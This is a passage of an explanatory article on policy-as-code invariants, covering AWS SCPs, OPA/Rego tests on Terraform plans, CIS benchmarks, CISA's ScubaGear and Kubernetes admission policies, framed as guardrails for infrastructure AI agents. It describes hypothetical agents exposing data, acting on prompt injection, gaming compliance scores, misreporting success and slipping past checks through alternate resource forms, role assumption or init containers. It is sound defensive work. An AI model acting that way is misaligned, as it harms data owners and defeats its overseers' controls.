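# Policy-as-code security invariants as guardrails against misconfiguration by AI agents

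## What is a security invariant, and where can it stop a change?

Policy-as-code is the practice of writing security or compliance rules in a form that a program can evaluate, and versioning and testing them like software. It is used mainly in cloud computing, where a few lines of configuration can determine whether a database is private or open to the internet. Engineers used to write nearly all of this configuration themselves, but they now delegate some of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work by calling tools. In this setting, the agents have permission to change infrastructure. A security invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, no matter who makes a change or why, whereas many other security rules tolerate occasional lapses.

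Much of this work uses infrastructure as code, meaning files that describe the infrastructure a tool then creates. The files are often written for Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that builds cloud resources, or Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across a cluster of machines. Errors in these files are a familiar source of trouble. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a paper on checking the repairs that language models make to infrastructure code, cites a 2025 industry report in which 65% of organisations had a cloud-related security incident within a year, with misconfiguration among the top causes. The paper focuses on model repairs that look correct and can get past a human reviewer, but leave the original hole open or add a new one. Infrastructure files have no test suite that would expose such mistakes.

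### Invariants, permissions, baselines and prompts

AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) defines a security invariant as a system property "that relates to the system's ability to prevent security issues from happening". It adds that invariants are "statements that will always hold true for your business and applications". Farris (2025) quotes both sentences in *Defining Security Invariants*, an essay for the security research firm Securosis, but also uses the word for the controls that enforce such statements. It helps to distinguish the two. "No customer-data bucket is public" is an invariant, and the setting or rule that keeps it true is a control, without which a firm has only stated an intention.

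Unlike a permission, an invariant grants nothing. According to AWS's *Identity Guide*, AWS refuses requests by default from every identity except an account's root user. An "allow" in a policy can permit a request, but an explicit "deny" overrides any number of allows, so an administrator whose role allows every action still cannot perform one that a deny covers. A firm can apply such a deny to many accounts at once with a service control policy (SCP), an AWS rule that caps what users and roles in an organisation's member accounts may do. AWS's *Preventative controls* points out that this cap stops unintended actions even where someone gave the access by accident. This is relevant to AI agents because NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (2026) lists permissions beyond what the current task needs among the common faults of agent systems.

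A security baseline is a written set of minimum security settings for a system. These settings are only advice until someone enforces them. A setting becomes an invariant when a firm locks it so that nobody can weaken it. Few firms would want to lock every setting. AWS's *Permission GuardRails* uses the term only for rules that rarely change and that block things an organisation never wants to allow.

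With agents, an invariant is most easily confused with an instruction in the prompt, because the same words ("never make a bucket public") can appear as either. An instruction in the prompt is only an input to a language model, whose output can vary even when the input does not. Farris and Septon (2026), in *AI Security Invariants*, accept that "will always hold true" becomes a matter of probability there, whereas automated reasoning tools can formally verify an SCP. Chris and Rich (2026), in *AI Invariants Part 1*, go further and rule out any non-deterministic process as a control point, including classifiers, the small models that scan prompts and responses for abuse. They argue that invariants can still be useful for non-deterministic agents, because people are non-deterministic too and security teams have managed to build invariants for them.

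The alternative is to enforce the rule outside the agent. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents a system that turns an agent's written instructions into formal rules, which a deterministic program applies to each action the agent attempts. A language model translates the instructions, so the firm still has to verify that each formal rule matches the sentence it came from.

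### The path of a change

A hypothetical firm has one AWS organisation (a group of accounts under common management) and one Kubernetes cluster. It stores customer records in a bucket, which is a container for files in AWS's storage service, S3, and keeps an audit log of changes to its accounts. It also has an infrastructure agent with administrator rights. A business partner cannot download a report from the bucket, so an employee asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent makes the bucket public. The partner can now download the report, but anyone else who finds the address can download the customer records.

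The change begins as an edit to a Terraform file. A scanner can check the file on the agent's own machine or when the agent submits the edit for review, and acting on a warning this early takes almost no effort. But an agent can skip a scanner that it runs itself, and NVIDIA's security teams do not consider a control effective if the agent can choose not to run it.

Next, a pipeline, the automated sequence that deploys code, runs Terraform. Terraform compares the file with what exists and produces a plan, a list of what it would create, change or delete. In HashiCorp's hosted service, the policy check comes after the plan and before the "apply" step that carries it out, according to *Run states and stages*. If a team has no policies and has turned on automatic approval, the run goes from plan to apply without a pause. It is better to check the plan than the file because Terraform has by then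 filled in most variables and worked out which existing resources the edit affects.

A policy engine and an enforcement point do the checking separately. The engine takes a rule and facts about the proposed change and returns a decision. The enforcement point is the point on the change's path where that decision takes effect and can stop the change. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for access control. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine and not an AI agent, only makes the decision. HashiCorp's documentation describes how its service combines the plan and details of the run into one structured file, which OPA receives as input.

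In OPA's introductory example, an organisation has five servers and two rules: no server reachable from the internet may offer unencrypted web traffic, and no server may offer telnet, an old and insecure way to log in remotely. The engine traces each server's ports to their networks, finds one server that violates each rule and returns the names. The calling software determines what happens next. A pipeline could halt the deployment, and a compliance team could run the same rules as a periodic audit of existing servers.

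If the plan passes, Terraform sends requests to AWS's API, the interface through which programs change the firm's accounts, and AWS checks each request against the caller's permissions and the organisation's caps. In the cluster, admission controllers, which are components of the Kubernetes API server, can reject or alter a request before the server stores the object. A check at the API covers more than a check in the pipeline. AWS's *Proactive controls* describes this gap for checks tied to CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool. These checks run when CloudFormation creates or updates a resource, and may not affect requests made from the web console, through other tools or directly to the API. The firm's agent has administrator rights, so if the pipeline refuses its edit, it could still open the bucket with one command to S3, without producing a plan to check. A deny at the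 API would block both attempts, provided that no other route to the bucket exists, a condition engineers call complete mediation.

Once AWS has stored the new setting, checks can only report or repair problems. Some checks have to wait until then because they need values that don't exist earlier, such as the network ports a provider assigns. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* describes evaluations that run after the apply step and raise an error immediately but don't block anything. Weeks later, an engineer may change the bucket by hand in the console, so that the running configuration no longer matches the file. This difference is called drift, and a check that reads only files will still pass because the file hasn't changed.

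### Refusing a change or finding it afterwards

A preventive control blocks a change before it takes effect, and a detective control finds a violation after it exists. AWS's *Control behavior and guidance* classifies SCPs and two related kinds of policy as preventive. It classifies the rules of AWS Config, a service that evaluates the settings of existing resources, as detective. It calls the CloudFormation checks "proactive"; they also block changes before they take effect, but only changes made through CloudFormation. AWS doesn't use these labels consistently. Its *Minimize risk through defense in depth* lists the account-wide setting that blocks public buckets as a proactive control in one passage and as part of the preventive layer in another.

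A detective control may flag the public bucket within minutes and an automatic repair may close it, but nobody can take back a copy of the customer records that a stranger made before then. Amazon's information security team started with detective controls, using custom reactive rules in each of thousands of accounts. According to an older post on the AWS Security Blog, the team wanted to block unsafe actions first and keep the reactive rules as a fallback.

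Prevention is not always possible, though. Farris gives the invariant that port 3389 on a Windows machine, which serves remote desktop access, may never be open to the world. To recognise a violation, a check has to confirm that the port range includes 3389, that the rule admits any address, that the machine has a public address and that it runs Windows. AWS's call for opening a port offers no condition that can test for all of this. Someone can also violate the invariant by attaching an existing firewall group that already allows this access to a Windows machine. Farris therefore turns to auto-remediation, a program that reacts to the event and closes the port. He wants it to act almost instantly, because the longer a misconfiguration lasts, the more likely it is that something depends on it. He also wants it to tell a human, because the file that opened the port is still wrong. He admits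 that his sample rule is too broad, since it would also change the firewall of Linux machines.

### Why motives do not matter to the check

A request to AWS includes the action, the resource, the caller's identity and circumstances such as the network address it came from, but not the reason for the request. The firm's agent might try to open the bucket because it misread what the employee asked for, because a document it had read contained a planted instruction (an attack called prompt injection), or because it intended to leak the records. The request would be the same in each case, and the deny would stop it.

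This means the firm does not have to determine what the agent is trying to do, which it has no reliable way of knowing. NVIDIA advises treating the model and the software around it as untrusted, whether mistaken, compromised or adversarial, and letting the environment they run in decide what is allowed. Safeguards inside the agent's own software rely on assumptions about how a model behaves, and NVIDIA argues that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A rule about the bucket does not depend on such assumptions, so the firm can keep it when it replaces the model. NVIDIA's teams claim that this kind of enforcement produces repeatable outcomes, but they concede that the policy itself may be mistaken.

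### Wording that can hold

A check can't consider the reason for a change, so its rule has to allow legitimate work from the start. The standard example is the internet gateway, the AWS component that connects a private network in the cloud (a virtual private cloud, or VPC) to the internet. Farris calls the rule "No one may attach an internet gateway" impractical because the firm probably does need gateways. Sooner or later somebody has to remove the control to attach one, and until they restore it, it doesn't restrict anyone, including the agent. The rule "Only the network team may attach an internet gateway" lets the network team do its job while the control stays on.

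Chris and Rich make it a principle that an invariant has no exceptions, not even for the founder, so whoever drafts it has to write any foreseeable exception into the rule itself. They start with a desired outcome (properly managed network address ranges) and turn it into a plain sentence (only the network team can create VPCs). Then they look for a place to enforce it, in this case an SCP that denies VPC creation to every role except the network team's. Farris's other sample invariants also have exceptions written into them. Only buckets that the security and privacy team has approved may be public, and nobody may share machine images with all AWS accounts "unless shared from the product publishing AWS account".

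An absolute rule can still work in a narrower scope. AWS's *Identity Guide* proposes one for an account whose network is finished and known to be correct, where an SCP can stop anyone from adding an internet gateway. The same SCP also denies actions in other services, such as Global Accelerator, that would give the network direct internet access even if new gateways were blocked.

The code can also differ from the sentence it is meant to enforce. One of Farris's invariants reads "Only Procurement may subscribe or accept an offer in AWS Marketplace", but the SCP he prints beneath it also exempts the cloud engineering role. This slip is harmless in an essay, but in the firm's own rules, the extra exempt role might be one that the agent can use.

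Any rule that allows only one team to make a change depends on the identity used for the request. The SCP checks the role making the request, so if the agent's administrator rights let it assume the network team's role, it can attach a gateway without violating the invariant as the SCP tests it.

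## How does a written security baseline become an automatic test?

A firm can start from the CIS Benchmarks, which are security baselines that the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes for operating systems, databases, cloud services and Kubernetes. The rules in a benchmark are written for people to read, such as "Ensure no 'root' user account access key exists". Somebody has to translate each rule into a test before a machine can check it.

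### How CIS builds a recommendation

Volunteers and vendors write the benchmarks by consensus. CIS (2026) credits the current Kubernetes benchmark to a community of users, vendors and subject experts, and thanks a group that reviewed changes to the Microsoft 365 benchmark every two weeks. A product's maker often takes part. Microsoft's Azure team, for example, helped with the benchmark for its managed Kubernetes service, which according to CIS's *New Release* spares customers from choosing between two sets of advice.

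A baseline written for thousands of organisations can't cover the particulars of any one of them. CIS (2020) described its AWS benchmark as guidance for a subset of AWS's services, with an emphasis on "foundational, testable, and architecture agnostic" settings. CIS can recommend that firms block public access to storage in general, but each firm has to write the rule "no customer-data bucket is public" itself, because only the firm knows which buckets hold customer data.

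Each recommendation has a title, a profile level, a description and a rationale. An audit procedure lists the commands or console steps that show the current value, and a remediation section explains how to change it. Google Cloud describes the two profile levels as essential (Level 1) and advanced (Level 2). Level 2 settings suit environments where security matters more than convenience, and can interfere with ordinary work.

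The audit procedure becomes the test, but the description may contain a condition that no command can check. One recommendation for EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, is to create clusters with public access to the Kubernetes API switched off. The description in iCompaas' copy of the text, *CIS Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) Benchmark* (2025), says to disable access from outside the cluster's own network "if it is not required". A program can check whether public access is off, but not whether the firm requires it. Whoever writes the test has to drop the condition or maintain a list of clusters that need public access.

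### Automated and manual recommendations

CIS gives every recommendation an assessment status. "Automated" means that a program can determine a pass or a fail without help, and "manual" means that a person has to do at least part of the checking. CIS (2025) reports that a program can assess 86.5% of the 452 rules in its version of a US defence department guide to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, an operating system. That comes to about 391 automated rules and 61 manual ones.

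The automated share for AWS appears to be lower, although the comparison is rough. The security company Tenable sells a scanner with its own test files for the benchmark. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v5.0.0 L1* estimates 41 items at Level 1, and its *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v5.0.0 L2* estimates 22 at Level 2, a total of 63. Security Hub, the AWS service that checks accounts against published standards, has 40 automated controls for the same version, according to AWS (2025). If each control matches one recommendation, about 23 items are left for a person or another tool.

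A written security baseline often doesn't become an automatic test. Kyverno (2025), the project behind a policy engine for Kubernetes, counts 46 recommendations in version 1.7.0 of the EKS benchmark but describes a test framework that implements 62 CIS controls. The number of checks in a tool is therefore a poor guide to how much of a benchmark it covers. The framework runs some checks on the plan and others on the live cluster. Both are necessary because 13 of the 46 recommendations concern the cluster's worker machines, and some of these cover file permissions, which exist only once a machine is running.

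A manual recommendation can become automated when someone writes a script for it. CIS (2025) reported in December that it had automated 12 recommendations for Azure's Kubernetes service this way. Independent projects also write tests, such as Aqua Security's kube-bench, an open-source scanner for the Kubernetes benchmark. It keeps its tests in plain text files so that developers can easily revise them when the benchmark changes (*Introduction to CIS Amazon EKS Benchmark and kube-bench*).

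The benchmarks change often enough for tools to fall behind. CIS released version 7.0.0 of the AWS benchmark in March 2026, according to the April update from CIS (2026), but in May AWS still listed 5.0.0 as the newest version that Security Hub supported. For version 7.0.0, Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L1* (2026) again estimates 41 items at Level 1, but Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L2* (2026) estimates 29 at Level 2. The Level 2 items include authorisation guardrails for every account in an organisation, which SCPs provide. The Kubernetes benchmark reached version 2.0.1 in May 2026, with support for Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35, and CIS (2026) listed no newer edition of either benchmark in its July update. A claim that a firm "meets the CIS Benchmark" means little without a version, a profile level and a statement of who checked the manual items.

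### How Open Policy Agent reaches a decision

Scanners such as kube-bench come with prewritten tests. A firm that also wants to test the rules in its own baseline can use a general policy engine such as OPA, which has no built-in knowledge of clouds or firewalls.

The calling program gives OPA an input that describes the situation in JSON, a text format for nested lists and named fields. For infrastructure code, the input is the Terraform plan. OPA can also hold data that the rules need but the plan doesn't contain, such as a list of approved networks. The rules are written in Rego, OPA's own language. The calling program then sends a query naming the rule to evaluate, and OPA returns the decision as JSON.

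A Rego rule is a set of conditions. OPA finds every combination of values that makes all of them true and adds one result for each. If a condition refers to a field that is missing from the input, the condition is undefined rather than false. The rule then produces nothing for that case, and OPA reports no error.

The decision has no effect until another program acts on it. By default, OPA's command-line tool returns the exit code for success even when its output lists violations, because the query itself ran without error. A pipeline that checks only the exit code will still apply the plan. The pipeline's author has to add an option or a few lines of script to stop the run when the list isn't empty. In HashiCorp's hosted service, each OPA policy can be set to "advisory", which shows a warning, or "mandatory", which halts the run.

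### A worked example: remote administration ports

The AWS benchmark recommends that no security group allow access from 0.0.0.0/0 to remote server administration ports. A security group is AWS's firewall for virtual machines, and 0.0.0.0/0 means every address in IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol. The usual ports are 22 for SSH, which gives a command line on Linux machines, and 3389 for Windows remote desktop. If such a port is open, anyone on the internet can try to guess passwords or exploit known software flaws.

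The hypothetical firm puts the port numbers into the supporting data, so that it can add a port later without touching the rule:

```json
{ "admin_ports": [22, 3389] }
```

The rule itself is short:

```rego
package firm.remote_admin

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
    rule := rc.change.after
    rule.cidr_ipv4 == "0.0.0.0/0"
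    some port in data.admin_ports
    opens(rule, port)
    msg := sprintf("%s opens port %d to the internet", [rc.address, port])
}

opens(rule, port) if {
    rule.from_port <= port
    port <= rule.to_port
}

opens(rule, _) if rule.ip_protocol == "-1"
```

The first block builds a list called `deny`. OPA goes through the resources in the plan, keeps those that open a port in a security group, and looks at the state each would have after the change. It compares the permitted address range with 0.0.0.0/0 and tests each port on the firm's list. If the range and a port both match, it adds a message naming the resource to `deny`.

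The other two blocks define what it means to open a port. A firewall rule covers a range, so one that opens ports 0 to 1000 also opens port 22, and a test for exactly "22" would miss it. The last line handles rules for all traffic. In Terraform, these have the protocol "-1" and no port numbers, so the range comparison can't match them. Without that line, a change that opened every port would pass the check.

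Suppose that an employee asks the firm's infrastructure agent to let a contractor log in to a Linux server from home. The contractor's home address changes from time to time, so the agent allows every address. With the irrelevant fields left out, the plan looks like this:

```json
{
  "resource_changes": [{
    "address": "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.contractor",
    "type": "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule",
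    "change": {
      "actions": ["create"],
      "after": {
        "cidr_ipv4": "0.0.0.0/0",
        "from_port": 22,
        "to_port": 22,
        "ip_protocol": "tcp"
      },
      "after_unknown": { "id": true }
    }
  }]
}
```

The pipeline sends the query `data.firm.remote_admin.deny`, and OPA returns a list with one message:

```json
["aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.contractor opens port 22 to the internet"]
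```

The pipeline stops. The agent reads the message and edits the file to admit only the address of the firm's private network gateway, through which the contractor can connect. In the new plan, the "after" part has a single different value:

```json
"after": {
  "cidr_ipv4": "203.0.113.7/32",
  "from_port": 22,
  "to_port": 22,
  "ip_protocol": "tcp"
}
```

The suffix "/32" limits the range to one address. OPA finds no combination that satisfies the rule and returns an empty list, so the pipeline applies the plan.

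This rule is still narrower than "no administration port is open to the world". It ignores IPv6, for which CIS has a separate recommendation. It also covers only one of the ways to open a port in Terraform. Terraform has an older resource type that does the same thing, and it lets authors write firewall rules inside the security group itself. An agent that used the older form out of habit would get past the check. The firm needs a block of Rego for each form, or a rule that rejects untested forms.

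The rule also depends on the shape of its input. HashiCorp's service puts the plan one level deeper, under `input.plan`, next to the details of the run. If the firm moved its rule to that service without changing the first condition, OPA would find no `resource_changes` at the path given in the rule and would return an empty list for every plan, the same result it gives for a safe one. The firm can guard against this by testing the rule as it would test other software. OPA includes a test runner, and the firm can keep the contractor's first plan as a permanent test case that the rule must reject.

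### Values that are unknown until Terraform applies the plan

Terraform can't always fill in a value in advance. The agent might write a firewall rule whose address range comes from a lookup that depends on another resource in the same plan. Terraform can run that lookup only after it has created the other resource. Until then it leaves the range out of "after" and marks it in a separate field:

```json
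"after": { "from_port": 22, "to_port": 22, "ip_protocol": "tcp" },
"after_unknown": { "id": true, "cidr_ipv4": true }
```

The condition on `cidr_ipv4` now refers to a missing field, so it is undefined, the rule produces no message, and the plan passes. If the lookup later returns 0.0.0.0/0, Terraform opens the port to every IPv4 address, and the log shows that the policy check succeeded.

A second block closes this gap by refusing any plan in which a relevant value is still unknown:

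```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
    some field in ["cidr_ipv4", "from_port", "to_port", "ip_protocol"]
    rc.change.after_unknown[field]
    msg := sprintf("%s: %s is unknown until apply", [rc.address, field])
}
```

Refusing plans with unknown values also blocks harmless ones. A common example reserves a new public address for an office gateway and, in the same run, opens port 22 to that address alone. The engineer or agent can split the work into two runs, so that the address exists before Terraform plans the firewall rule, or send plans with unknown values to a person for approval. Letting them through and relying on a later check is riskier for ports than for many other settings. Farris found that AWS's call for opening a port contains too little information for a policy to test, so the next check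 may come only after the port is open.

The firm could also write the check as an `allow` rule that is false by default and becomes true only when the address range is on an approved list. A missing value then leads to a refusal, whereas a `deny` rule passes anything it does not match. The `allow` form suits settings with few legitimate values. It is harder to maintain for a whole plan, because someone has to describe every kind of acceptable change.

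### What a compliance score measures

Once a firm runs many such tests, its tools usually condense the results into a compliance score, the number of checks passed divided by the number that ran. A score of 95 out of 100 means that five checks failed, but it doesn't measure how much harm those failures could do. In version 7.0.0 of the AWS benchmark, Tenable lists "Maintain current AWS account contact details" and "Ensure no 'root' user account access key exists" as separate Level 1 items. A simple count gives them equal weight, although an outdated telephone number can delay a warning from AWS and a stolen root key can give an attacker control of the account.

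The score can therefore rise while security gets worse. If an agent corrects the contact details and the security contact but creates a root key, two checks start to pass and one starts to fail, and the firm's score rises from 95 to 96. This could happen with any agent whose task is to improve the score, even if the agent doesn't intend it. Turning off a failing check also raises the score, because that check is no longer counted.

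A score can also miss a new violation because of how it counts failures. Many tools count a check as failed when at least one resource violates it. If the firm already has one public bucket with marketing images, the check on public buckets has already failed, so making the customer-data bucket public does not lower the score further. A firm can reduce these problems by weighting checks by severity and by alerting on each new violation separately from the total. It can also fail the whole test if any invariant is violated.

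Even a perfect score reflects only the configuration at the time of the scan. kube-bench and Security Hub's checks are detective controls, so an agent can open a port just after one scan and leave it open until the next.

### A baseline the US government made compulsory

The largest public example of a baseline turned into Rego rules comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA) project produces baselines for cloud office software. In December 2024, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 25-01 (*BOD 25-01*) made the Microsoft 365 baselines mandatory for federal civilian agencies. The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

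The directive required agencies to list their tenants (an organisation's own instance of a cloud service) by 21 February 2025, deploy CISA's assessment tools by 25 April, and implement all mandatory policies by 20 June. A new tenant has to meet these policies before the agency authorises it. The baselines mark mandatory policies with "shall" and recommended ones with "should". In August 2025, CISA's list contained 51 mandatory policies, 20 of them for Entra ID, Microsoft's service for accounts and logins.

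One of these sentences requires two to eight users to have the Global Administrator role, which a program can check by counting them. Another requires agencies to give privileged users "finer-grained roles" instead, which a program can test only after someone has chosen a measurable substitute for that requirement. Each policy has an identifier with a version number, such as MS.AAD.3.3v2, which ties a test result to the exact wording in force at the time.

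CISA's *ScubaGear* runs the tests, following the same path as the worked example. According to its documentation, scripts first query Microsoft's APIs for the tenant's settings. The tool then calls OPA to compare the settings with Rego policies written for the baselines, and writes the results to a report. The assessment does not change the tenant, so ScubaGear is a detective control, and an administrator has to fix whatever it finds.

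ScubaGear's report avoids some of the faults of a single score by colour-coding each result. According to CISA's guidance for agencies, green marks a passed check, red a mandatory policy that the tenant doesn't meet, and yellow a recommended policy that it doesn't meet. Grey marks policies that ScubaGear can't evaluate through Microsoft's APIs, so a person has to check them. The colours show readers whether a failed policy is mandatory or recommended, but two red results may still differ greatly in the harm they could cause.

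Agencies can adapt the test in a configuration file. If emergency accounts are exempt from certain policies, agencies have to list them there, or the tool will report a failure. An agency's authorising official may also accept the risk of departing from a mandatory policy. The agency then marks the policy as omitted and gives a reason and an optional end date. CISA warns that omissions can create blind spots in the assessment. It prefers to run the scans itself, through a service called ScubaConnect, but agencies may run ScubaGear on their own and upload the results every quarter.

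ScubaGear is still in active use, and CISA announced version 2.0 in October 2026. It now collects settings through direct API calls but still compares them with Rego policies (Zorz, 2026, *CISA updates ScubaGear and ScubaGoggles, and says Microsoft 365 checks get faster*). The new version also scores the severity of risky applications, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates ScubaGear and ScubaGoggles Tools*. ScubaGoggles, the companion tool for Google Workspace, now reads settings through an API in near real time instead of relying on administrators' event logs. Current settings matter because a correct rule can give a wrong answer when its input is out of date.

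Compliance has been much slower than the development of the tools. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had not implemented all the mandatory policies by the June 2025 deadline. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* adds that 53 missed the deadline for deploying the tools and 40 missed the deadline for listing their tenants. By February 2026, the share of agencies that still fell short had dropped only from 86% to 76%, according to figures in SC Media's *Federal agencies fail to meet cloud security directive deadline*.

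CISA held more than 80 outreach sessions to help agencies, and people downloaded its tools over 130,000 times. But the inspector general concluded that CISA has no power to compel agencies to carry out its directives (also reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, Starks, 2026). Federal law requires agencies to comply, yet CISA can only set the rules, measure the results and report them. The figure of 88 agencies has the opposite weakness to a compliance score, because it counts an agency that missed one mandatory policy the same as an agency that missed them all, and so doesn't show how exposed any of them was.

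## How does a Kubernetes cluster refuse a change?

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The smallest thing Kubernetes runs is a pod, which consists of one or more containers on the same machine. Users usually submit a larger object, such as a Deployment, which describes a pod and the number of copies to run. A controller, a program inside the cluster, then creates the pods. Administrators sort objects into namespaces, often one for each team.

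Engineers, pipelines, controllers and AI agents all change the cluster by sending requests to its API server, which stores accepted objects in a database called etcd. A rule at the API server therefore covers both commands that an agent runs directly and changes that come through the pipeline.

### From request to storage

The API server first authenticates the request by working out who sent it, for example from a certificate or a token. If it can't, it returns error 401. It then checks whether that user is authorised to perform the requested action on that kind of object, and returns error 403 if not. According to Kubernetes' guide to API access, a cluster can have several authorisation modules, and approval from one of them is enough. However, a rejection from any one admission controller ends the request.

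Authorisation determines whether the hypothetical firm's agent may create objects such as pods in a namespace, but it does not check their contents. Admission controllers can read the contents, so they can accept an ordinary pod from the agent and reject one that could take over the machine it runs on.

Admission has two phases. Mutating controllers run first and can alter the object. One of them, AlwaysPullImages, changes every new pod so that the cluster fetches its software packages again with valid credentials, instead of reusing a copy that another team's pod left on the machine. Validating controllers run second and can only accept or reject the object. Kubernetes (2018) describes this phase as allowing "the enforcement of invariants on particular API resources", and places it last so that the object can't change after the check. Otherwise, a mutating controller could add a dangerous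 helper container to a pod that had already passed.

The server also checks that the object fits its schema, for instance that a port number is a number. Kubernetes' access guide lists this check after admission, but many diagrams put it between the two admission phases. Either way, the object must pass both admission and the schema check before the server writes it to etcd.

According to Kubernetes' overview of admission controllers, requests to read objects skip admission. If the agent's role lets it read secrets (the objects that store passwords and keys), no admission rule can stop the agent from reading them, so the firm has to remove that permission.

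### Built-in levels for pods

The quickest way to add a rule is Pod Security Admission, a controller that comes with Kubernetes and is on by default. It compares pods with one of three levels, which Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines field by field:

- **Privileged** has no restrictions and is meant for system software that trusted users manage.
- **Baseline** blocks the known ways for a container to gain control of its machine. It forbids privileged containers, access to the machine's own network and processes, and volumes that expose directories on the machine's disk.
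- **Restricted** also requires containers to run as an ordinary user instead of root, and to give up all of root's special powers except the one for opening low-numbered network ports.

A pod that leaves all its security settings blank passes the baseline level but fails the restricted one, which requires some protections to be set explicitly.

An administrator chooses a level by putting labels on a namespace:

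```yaml
metadata:
  name: shop
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
```

The "enforce" label rejects pods that violate the baseline level. A pod that meets only the baseline level gets through, but the "warn" label sends the user a warning. A third mode, "audit", records violations in the cluster's log. The levels change over time. Since version 1.34, for example, baseline has also forbidden health checks that name another host. Another label can pin a namespace to an older version of the standard, but the namespace then lacks the later protections.

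Pod Security Admission can read only a pod's security fields and the settings for its namespace. A firm can't add its own rules to it, such as a requirement that all software come from the firm's registry.

Enforcement also happens later than an agent might expect. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, the "enforce" mode applies to pods but not to the objects that create them. If the agent submits a Deployment with a privileged container, the API server accepts the Deployment but rejects each pod the controller then tries to create. No privileged container runs, but the agent has received a success message and may report that the job is done. The "warn" and "audit" modes do apply to Deployments, so in the namespace above the agent would at least get a warning with its success message. The firm should also have the agent confirm that the pods have started.

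### Rules that run inside the API server

A firm can write its own rules with ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which became generally available in version 1.30 (Kubernetes, 2024). The rules use CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for expressions that evaluate to true or false. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the policy holds the logic, and a separate binding specifies where it applies and what happens after a violation: deny the request, warn the user or add a note to the audit log. A policy without a binding has no effect. An optional parameter object holds values that differ between environments, such as a limit of 3 copies in testing and 100 elsewhere.

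A CEL expression can read the new object, the version already stored, the parameters, the namespace and details of the request, including the user's name and groups. It can also check whether the user has another permission. A rule could let only the network team's group change certain objects, like the SCP that reserves VPC creation for that team.

CEL policies cannot call other systems. Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the design document for the feature, states that nobody expects to add this ability. A policy can check that the name of a container image (the packaged software) begins with the address of the firm's registry, but it can't contact a signing service to verify that the image is genuine. It also can't look up other objects in the cluster, except the namespace and the parameters.

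In exchange for these limits, a CEL policy runs inside the API server. This avoids three drawbacks that the document lists for the older method, in which the API server sends each request to a separate program: somebody has to host and maintain that program, every check needs another trip over the network, and the program may be down when a request arrives.

### The example policy against privileged containers

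A container is normally isolated from its machine and from other containers. A privileged container has most of that isolation turned off, so a program inside it can usually take control of the machine. The Kubernetes project published a policy that forbids such containers in a post about version 1.36. The post introduced a way to load policies from files on the API server's disk, which Kubernetes (2026) moved to beta in version 1.37, but the same logic works in an ordinary policy. Kubernetes' example starts with the requests it covers:

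```yaml
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    resources: ["pods"]
```

The empty quotation marks stand for Kubernetes' core group of objects, to which pods belong. The policy covers requests to create or update pods, but not to delete them. Like Pod Security Admission, it takes effect only when a Deployment's controller tries to create the pods, because it doesn't check the Deployment itself.

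The policy then combines three lists into one, which it names `allContainers`. In outline, the expression is:

```text
  the pod's containers
+ its initContainers, or [] if it has none
+ its ephemeralContainers, or [] if it has none
```

Ordinary containers run the application. Init containers run before it to prepare something, such as a folder or a setting. Engineers add temporary ephemeral containers to a running pod to investigate a fault. Kubernetes keeps each kind in a separate list, and a container in any of them can be privileged. If the policy checked only `containers`, an agent could run a privileged program by declaring its container as an init container, and the program could change the machine within seconds.

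Most pods have no init or ephemeral containers, so the expression uses `has` to test whether each of these two lists exists and supplies an empty list (`[]`) if it doesn't. Without this test, CEL would produce an error when it tried to read the missing field, and the cluster would refuse the change because the example sets its failure policy to "Fail". Rego, by contrast, treats a missing field as undefined and reports nothing.

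The test itself comes next:

```text
!variables.allContainers.exists(c,
  has(c.securityContext) && has(c.securityContext.privileged) &&
  c.securityContext.privileged == true)
```

The expression goes through the combined list, calling each container `c`. `exists` is true if at least one container has a security section, that section has a "privileged" setting, and the setting is switched on. The exclamation mark at the start reverses the result, so the whole expression is false if the pod has a privileged container and true otherwise. If it is false, the user gets the message "Privileged containers are not allowed".

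The binding sets the action to "Deny" and applies the policy to every namespace except `kube-system`, where Kubernetes keeps its own components.

The example's match rule names only `pods`, so it doesn't cover ephemeral containers, which engineers add through a separate part of the API, `pods/ephemeralcontainers`. An agent with the right permission could therefore add a privileged debugging container to a running pod without triggering the policy. A firm that copies the example should add `pods/ephemeralcontainers` to the rule's list of resources.

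### One refused pod and one accepted pod

Suppose that an employee asks the firm's agent to install a search database in the `shop` namespace. The database won't start because the machine's limit on memory mappings is too low. The agent finds a common remedy online, an init container that raises the limit, which works only if the container is privileged:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
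  name: search
  namespace: shop
spec:
  initContainers:
  - name: raise-limit
    image: registry.example.com/tools:1.0
    command: ["sysctl", "-w", "vm.max_map_count=262144"]
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
  containers:
  - name: search
    image: registry.example.com/search:4.2
```

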